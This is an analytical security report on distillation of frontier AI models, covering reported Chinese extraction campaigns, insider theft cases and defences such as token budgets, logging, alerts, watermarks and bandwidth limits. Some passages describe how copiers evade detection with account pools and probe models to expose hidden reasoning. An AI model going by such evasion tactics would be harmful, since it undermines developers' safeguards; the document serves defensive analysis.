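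The advisory also calls DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out data acquired through distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, published in December 2024. It covers only the final training run and, as the report states, excludes earlier research and experiments. Most of the models on the list came out later and can't have contributed to that run. The outputs would also have been cheap. At $20 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $200,000, less than 4 percent of the quoted figure. The agencies would have a stronger point if they meant what American companies spent developing the abilities in question, which is far more than any customer pays for the outputs.

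The claim about Moonshot's newest model is harder to judge. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that the company used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June 2026, and Moonshot was already defending K3 against accusations of copying in July. Three weeks of training would have been quick, but it is possible. However, Anthropic describes only one attempt to copy Fable in its September report, and that was by Zhipu. Anthropic also says that most of the requests Moonshot relayed in the period it examined went to Claude Opus. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic left out, but they don't describe any.

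### Denials and doubts

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. DeepSeek didn't immediately answer Bloomberg's questions in January 2025, and Alibaba didn't immediately answer questions about Anthropic's letter. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since companies often refuse to discuss legal disputes.

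Some Chinese critics object more to how distillation is labelled than to the facts. A centre at Fudan University (2026) describes it as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as intellectual property theft and a security threat. Distillation is common, but that doesn't excuse false identities or stolen payment cards, and most of Anthropic's complaint is about how the developers got access.

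American developers have also trained on competitors' outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output in training xAI's models. The Institute for Law & AI argues that "theft" is the wrong word even for unauthorised distillation, because the copier never obtains the weights or source code and copyright doesn't cover what the student model learns. These are good arguments about what to call the practice and how to regulate it, but they aren't evidence of how well it works.

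The accusers' claims about how much distillation helped go well beyond their evidence. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't show how much the models improved. Anthropic says that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. In September it said its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gave no scores.

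Exchange counts are hard to convert into training gains. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used for its own distilled models. If each exchange were as long as one of those samples, about 8,000 tokens, the total would be 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. That could help in a narrow area, especially if DeepSeek chose its prompts well, but it is too little to explain a whole model's capabilities.

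MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may represent far fewer tasks. Anthropic says MiniMax sought coding-agent capabilities, and an agent may send a new request at every step. At 100 requests per task, roughly the length of Ahmad and colleagues' transcripts, 13 million exchanges would make 130,000 transcripts, fewer than those researchers collected from open models. MiniMax would have had a stronger teacher, but the specialised student model Ahmad and colleagues trained gained only moderately even from their larger set.

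DeepSeek's own assessment also suggests that distillation has not closed the gap. In its report on V4, quoted by Lawfare, the company puts the model three to six months behind the best models. Lawfare links DeepSeek's difficulties to its shortage of computing power, which copied answers can't relieve. But one would also expect a lag of a few months from a company that waits for each American release and then copies it, so both sides can cite this figure.

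### Exchanges per account

The campaigns are more informative about the logistics of extraction. Anthropic's February total of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 exchanges per account. The other disclosures allow the same calculation, though companies may define an account or an exchange differently.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
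|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 16 million | 24,000 | not given | 670 | unknown |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 270 | 13 |
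| Campaign against OpenAI, two busiest days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Zhipu's row is calculated as if all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts, which Anthropic implies but doesn't state. Alibaba's averages are also rough, because some of its accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well.

Companies spread their requests across many accounts for several reasons. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and bans the accounts it catches, so a company copying the model needs replacements ready. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Using pools of premium accounts also avoids usage caps, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). It also makes each account look more like an ordinary customer's. At four requests per account, as in the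 campaign against OpenAI, a single user's volume would hardly look unusual.

An insider may face neither regional blocks nor usage caps, so one account could collect as much as thousands of outside accounts. The employee with 100 parallel streams would collect 86,400 traces a day, 100 times as many as the average account in Alibaba's campaign handled on its busiest day. If the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged 2,000 tokens of output (a guess), they contained 32 billion tokens. The same employee could collect that much in 37 days, less than the six weeks that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview to themselves before its announcement.

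Alibaba's campaign is harder for one person to match. At 2,000 tokens each, 151 million exchanges would take the employee almost a year. On the campaign's busiest day, Alibaba received as much text as about 700 streams produce. The employee's use would also all appear under one name, whereas the outsiders' many accounts, though a burden to maintain, gave them some concealment.

An insider might also need fewer exchanges, because outsiders waste requests on attempts that fail. Anthropic describes one developer that sent over 12,000 requests to find out which techniques would expose Claude's reasoning, and Claude rejected the vast majority. A researcher with permission to read raw traces has no reason to do this. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It turned instead to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose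 protections it considered weaker. An employee with access to a limited-refusal version of Fable would not have had to settle for an older model.

All the reported campaigns relied on public or commercial access, and the counts include only activity that the companies detected there, so the comparison can't show how often insiders copy models or how likely they are to be caught. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the public. That is mildly reassuring about those models, but a system that looks for fake accounts and proxy networks would not detect an employee copying a model through a genuine login.

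## Limiting and detecting extraction by people with internal access

Courts have heard cases against employees accused of taking an AI company's documents, and intruders have gained access to internal systems and at least one restricted model. But no publicly known prosecution or lawsuit against an insider has centered on a model's outputs. The known cases are still a useful guide to how long a trusted person can go unnoticed and what eventually exposes them.

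### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in its data centres. Google logged file transfers, monitored data leaving its network, required two-factor login, and restricted these files to employees whose work involved them, including Ding.

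In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files, this time while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted all copies. Google still didn't know about the earlier uploads. The Wire China reports that on 29 December Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had pitched his own start-up to investors. They then searched his activity logs and found the rest of the uploads, 19 months after the first one. Investigators also discovered from camera footage that Google's badge records wrongly placed him in his American office on three days that month when he was in China.

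A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge overturned the espionage counts in August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

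Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding stole more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 6 MB of plain text. The 32 GB in the nine-day example is over 5,000 times as much, so someone copying a model's skills broadly would have to move far more data than Ding did. But that data could be harder to recognize as stolen, because a model's solution to a mathematics problem looks harmless, while a chip design is obviously confidential.

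### Xuechen Li and xAI

In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. According to xAI's complaint, the company discovered the copying in a routine review of security logs after he resigned. A judge issued a temporary restraining order against Li that September.

xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that it had obtained trade secrets through Li. A federal judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that case on 15 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Her ruling did not settle the separate suit against Li. xAI alleged that Li had discussed information connected to Grok 4 in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. As IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* recounts, Lin found that asking candidates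 about their past work is a routine part of hiring. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked there.

If a developer suspected a rival of training on stolen outputs, good evidence against its own employee might not be enough. The developer would also have to connect the outputs to the rival's model and probably show that the rival knew where they came from.

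### Intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker took details about the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. No charges are publicly known.

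Researchers from Cathedral, an outside group, found a similar weakness at Anthropic in 2026. They used an AI agent to get into the company's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They saw meeting notes, Slack messages and some pay information. Anthropic says they did not reach source code, weights or the model's responses to customers, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it.

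The group that gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's login in April 2026 came closest to output extraction, because they could query the model but are not known to have taken any files. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, citing Bloomberg, they and the login's owner belonged to the same private Discord channel. They also used information from a data leak at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

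The group reportedly used Mythos for simple tasks, such as building websites, and nobody has accused it of training a model on the answers. Anthropic said at the time that it had no sign of access beyond the contractor's environment. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes the contractor's worker sharing access with colleagues, which would mean an insider let others in. The press accounts mention no legal action against the group.

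Tips from outsiders led Google to Ding's earlier uploads and Anthropic to the contractors who had misused an API key. Google already had the evidence in its logs but had no reason to search them.

### Access by need

A company can reduce the risk of extraction by letting fewer people query an unreleased model. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year (an invented figure). The chance that at least one person does so is 26 percent with 3,000 people and 2 percent with 200. Restricting access also leaves an intruder fewer useful accounts to compromise.

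Limiting access to employees who need it would not have stopped Ding, and it can't stop a researcher whose job is to study the new model. It would also seriously hamper developers, who want many employees to use new models early to find faults and speed up their own work. A company could open the standard version widely and reserve half-trained checkpoints and limited-refusal variants for the teams that study them. This would inconvenience few employees, since most programmers have no use for a model that helps with biological weapons, and it would protect the outputs that are most dangerous as training data for a student model.

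Contractors are the easiest group to restrict because the company assigns their tasks. A person hired to compare answers on a feedback platform needs access to that platform and perhaps one model, but not general access to the company's models.

### Personal token budgets

A budget limits how much one account can collect, whatever its owner's reasons. If each employee could receive 10 million output tokens a day, collecting the 8 billion tokens in the example would take 800 days instead of nine. By then, the model would be several generations out of date. But collecting 10,000 traces for a single narrow skill would take only ten days, and collecting 1,000 would take one. Budgets therefore protect against broad copying much better than against the collection of a small, carefully chosen dataset.

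Such a budget would be about twice the average use on Anthropic's internal platform, if the earlier estimate of 16 billion tokens a day and the guess of 3,000 users are right. But it would stop the heaviest legitimate users almost immediately. The OpenAI engineer with the record week may have received 600 million output tokens a day, 60 times the limit. Such users would need exceptions, and they often have the best access to new models.

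Exceptions can still be useful if a manager has to approve them for a stated project and a fixed period. Reviewers can then compare the account's use with the project. The budget should count output separately from input, because input usually makes up most of an agent's total.

Contractors could have much tighter budgets. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, they averaged about 2,700 exchanges each over roughly a year, so a limit a few times higher would rarely interrupt honest work.

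### Separate permission for traces and log-probabilities

Most employees don't need raw traces or log-probabilities to use a model, so a company could require separate permission for them. This would be most useful for log-probabilities, which training software uses constantly but can use without letting a person download them. A researcher who needs them for an experiment could get access for a particular model and a limited time. The company should first restrict any tool that scores whatever text an employee submits, since that is the most useful to someone trying to copy the model.

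Restricting raw traces achieves less, since Javaheri and colleagues trained student models almost as well on traces rebuilt from summaries, at least for short mathematics problems. It is also more disruptive, because people who supervise models have to read the models' reasoning. A company could give these reviewers only the sessions they need, not the whole archive. With a limit of 50 sessions a week, the number Anthropic's researchers review by hand, seeing a thousand would take 20 weeks. But an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack requires many transcripts at once, so the company would need to be able to lift the limit quickly.

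### Logs tied to a person

A log that records the person, the model, the time and the full text of each exchange can show exactly what left through an account. Such a log matters most after a tip or a resignation, as it did with Ding. It also deters employees who know about it. Budgets and alerts depend on it too, because a company can't measure a person's use if several people share a login or an agent runs under a general service account.

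Logs identify an account, though, not necessarily the person using it, so an intruder's activity on a compromised account is recorded under the victim's name. Google tried to reduce this uncertainty by authenticating every device and comparing login locations with badge records. The system alerted the security team if an employee badged into one building while their account was active from an address elsewhere. Such checks are more useful for catching an intruder than for catching an employee who misuses their access from their own desk.

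At 16 billion output tokens a day, Anthropic's platform would produce about 64 GB of text a day, or 23 TB a year, which is inexpensive to store. The loss of privacy and candour is a bigger problem, since employees may hesitate to ask a model about a half-formed idea or a problem with their manager if security staff can read the conversation.

The log is also a target because it contains the model's outputs together with realistic prompts from the company's own experts. One day of logs would be twice the size of the 32 GB example, and someone who could read the whole log wouldn't need to query the model. A company that logs everything therefore has to guard the log more closely than the chat tool and record who opens it.

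### Alerts on volume and breadth

Alerts are meant to identify someone copying a model before anyone reports them. The Center for a New American Security sorts the signs of adversarial distillation into four categories: what the prompts ask for, who is asking, where the traffic comes from, and how the account behaves over time. When an employee copies a model, the identity is real and the traffic comes from the company's own network, so only the prompts and the account's behaviour can reveal the copying. A compromised account gives the company more signs to detect, because an intruder is likely to differ from the owner in location, device, working hours or subject.

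Usage volume is the simplest thing to measure, but it varies so much that a single threshold for everyone would work badly. Comparing each person's usage with that of others in the same job, and with their own in previous months, is fairer and more informative. Anyone who suddenly starts receiving 864 million output tokens a day, as in the example, would stand out in almost any job.

Unusual breadth may be a better clue to general copying. A programmer's prompts tend to concentrate on a few projects, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately chose questions from 50 subject areas. One way to measure this is the effective number of topics:

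K = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of an account's prompts on topic i. K is 2.2 for a programmer who spends 80 percent of prompts on one topic and 5 percent on each of four others, and 50 for someone who spreads prompts evenly over 50 topics. A company could sort the prompts by topic automatically, without anyone reading them, and have a person review only the extreme cases.

This measure misses anyone who wants to extract only one skill, and it flags people whose job is to test a model on everything. The Frontier Model Forum warns that each common method of adversarial distillation also has benign uses. Inside a developer, staff who build training data routinely ask a model for thousands of worked solutions, have it criticise other answers, and use it as a grader. Prompts are therefore least useful for detecting extraction in some of the teams with the most access.

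False alarms also add up. Suppose one of 3,000 employees is copying a model, and a weekly alert has a 90 percent chance of flagging the copier and a 1 percent chance of flagging each honest employee. It would flag about 30 innocent people a week, and the copier in most weeks. Checking each case for two hours would occupy one or two analysts, which a large developer can afford. But if only one employee a year tried this, the analysts would examine more than 1,500 innocent cases for each real one, and might start checking cases less carefully.

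Alerting only when use is both high-volume and broad would remove many false alarms, but evaluators and data teams would still trigger alerts because their use is both. For these teams, comparing use with approved projects would work better than any general threshold. Employees are more likely to accept alerts if the company tells them what it measures and who can see the results.

### Watermarks and planted markers

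Watermarks and planted markers can help a developer trace a student model back to stolen outputs after a copier has trained it. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at every step, usually called green and red, and the software slightly favours green tokens. A reader doesn't notice, but someone with the key can count them. In unmarked text about half the tokens are green, so for T tokens of which G are green, the test is

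z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The higher z is, the less likely the excess arose by chance. A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that an investigator with the student's weights can detect this preference even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked.

Suppose 51.5 percent of a student's tokens are green. The certainty then depends on how much text the developer can collect from it.

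| Tokens checked | Green tokens | z | Chance of a result this high without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 515 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 5,150 | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| 100,000 | 51,500 | 9.5 | less than one in a billion billion |

A developer could give every employee a different key, so that a match would identify the account as well as the model. It would then need stronger evidence, because with 3,000 keys, a threshold of z = 3 would flag about four innocent accounts by chance. At z = 9.5, chance matches would not be a realistic concern.

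Watermarks interfere less with research than antidistillation sampling, which deliberately makes outputs worse for training. But they still restrict the model's choice of words, and they work poorly where it has little choice, as in much computer code. A developer that trains its own smaller models on watermarked outputs may also pass the watermark on to them. If it releases one of those models, a rival that copies it could pick up a weak form of the internal watermark, so finding it there would be ambiguous evidence of internal extraction.

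A planted marker is a distinctive detail that the model gives to only one account or group, such as an invented name in answer to an obscure question. If a rival's model later gives the same name, the match is probably not a coincidence. A random eight-digit number would be stronger evidence, since a model that had never seen it would have a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing it. But a single marker among 800,000 examples may have no detectable effect on the rival's model. Barbero and colleagues found that models were more likely to reproduce examples that appeared in several versions, so a developer would need to plant related markers repeatedly. The markers also have to be harmless, because an employee who came across one might believe it.

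Neither method prevents extraction, and both require the developer to be able to query the student model. A commercial rival would eventually have to offer its model to customers, but a government could keep one for its own use. In the cases Anthropic described in 2026, it relied on account records and request metadata to identify the copiers, so these markers are largely untested in real disputes.

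### Why bandwidth limits do little against text

In 2025, Anthropic described a limit on outbound bandwidth that would make a theft of its weights slow enough to notice. If the limit were 386 kilobytes a second, a 1 TB model would take 30 days to copy out. The same limit would affect the outputs in the nine-day example very differently.

| Material | Size | Time to transfer at the limit |
|---|---|---|
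| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | 30 days |
| Text of 800,000 traces | 32 GB | 23 hours |
| The 20 highest log-probabilities at each step | 960 GB | 29 days |
| Full probability distributions | 3.2 PB | 263 years |

A hundred streams, each running at 100 tokens a second, together produce about 40 kilobytes a second. That is roughly a tenth of the limit, so the limit wouldn't delay the text.

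Lowering the limit would soon block legitimate work. A limit that made 32 GB take 30 days to extract would be about 12 kilobytes a second. If the estimate of 16 billion tokens a day is right, Anthropic's internal platform would need around 740 kilobytes a second for its normal answers, which is already more than the assumed limit for weights. A company therefore has to let ordinary answers through by a separate route or set a higher limit overall.

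Answers are also meant to leave the secure systems, because employees read them on their own computers. Slowing one account's answers would amount to giving that account a token budget, but bandwidth limits help protect log-probabilities collected in bulk.

### What security guidance covers

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) remains a standard reference on protecting advanced models from theft. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Its main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and running an insider threat programme.

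These measures only partly protect outputs. An insider threat programme can cover any kind of theft, but a company could keep its weights on one well-guarded system and still let thousands of employees query the model without limit. RAND also recommends hardening the interfaces through which people use a model, to stop the weights from leaving that way, but a hardened interface can still return a valuable answer to every prompt.

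More recent guidance does cover outputs, but mainly those that outsiders collect. The Center for a New American Security points out that American companies have invested heavily in insider threat programmes and cybersecurity to protect weights, and that distillation bypasses these defences because it doesn't require the weights. Its definition of adversarial distillation includes using misrepresented credentials, which would cover an intruder in a compromised account. But the definition also requires a foreign adversary, or an entity under its jurisdiction or direction, to benefit, so it wouldn't cover an employee who copied a model for an American competitor.

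The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes the methods in more detail, but it doesn't discuss staff access. A developer that wants rules for its own staff has to combine the advice on insiders with the advice on outputs.

Ordinary employment contracts give developers some protection against extraction by staff. Google's agreement required Ding to use confidential information only for the company's benefit and to keep no copies when he left. An employee who saved an unreleased model's answers for a rival would presumably break terms like these, if the outputs counted as confidential. A developer may therefore have a clearer legal claim against an employee than against a customer, who has broken only the terms of use. No court is known to have ruled on such a claim over model outputs.

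### The September 2026 advisory applied to staff

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory for companies whose customers may be copying their models. It recommends that they immediately start detecting suspicious activity, altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, and sharing information with other companies. Help Net Security lists the more detailed indicators and countermeasures, some of which apply much better than others to people with internal access.

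| Recommendation for customers | Applied to internal access | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify who is behind each account | The company knows its employees, but often relies on vendors to check contractors | Mainly for contractors |
| Flag continuous use with no idle periods | Employees routinely leave agents running overnight | Poorly |
| Flag new accounts that reach their maximum use quickly | A sudden rise is suspicious in any account, compared with its past and with similar jobs | Well |
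| Flag sudden changes in identifying metadata | A new device or location may mean a compromised account | Well |
| Compare subscription use with API use | Employees don't buy subscriptions | No |
| Alter answers or substitute a weaker model | Employees would base research on false results | Only for a confirmed intruder |
| Add controlled noise to outputs | The noise can make the model less accurate for everyone | Poorly |
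| Train models to resist jailbreaks | Some staff have legitimate access to versions that refuse less | Partly |
| Share indicators with other companies | Addresses used by intruders are useful to others, but records about an employee raise privacy problems | Mainly for intruders |

Detection carries over best to insiders, provided the company sets new baselines. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for "enterprise-scale throughput patterns", which are a reasonable warning sign for an individual subscriber. At an AI developer, one engineer's agents may use as much as a small business, so the same threshold would flag many researchers. It is more useful to compare each person's usage with that of colleagues who do similar work.

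Altering answers is the recommendation least suited to staff. Providers can give a suspected customer shallower reasoning or quietly switch them to a less capable model, and if the suspicion is wrong, that customer gets somewhat worse answers. Altering an employee's answers by mistake could corrupt a safety test or lead engineers to train the next model on deliberately inconsistent data. The agencies recognise part of this problem, since they say that AI safety researchers and outside evaluators should know when a provider changes a model's responses. Many of those researchers are insiders, so a company that followed this advice would have to tell some of the people whose access it was trying to control.

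Altering answers makes more sense once the company has confirmed that an intruder is using an account, but even then it can disable the account instead. An intruder who loses a staff login has to break in again, whereas someone copying a model through customer accounts often switches to another account in a pool when one is cut off.
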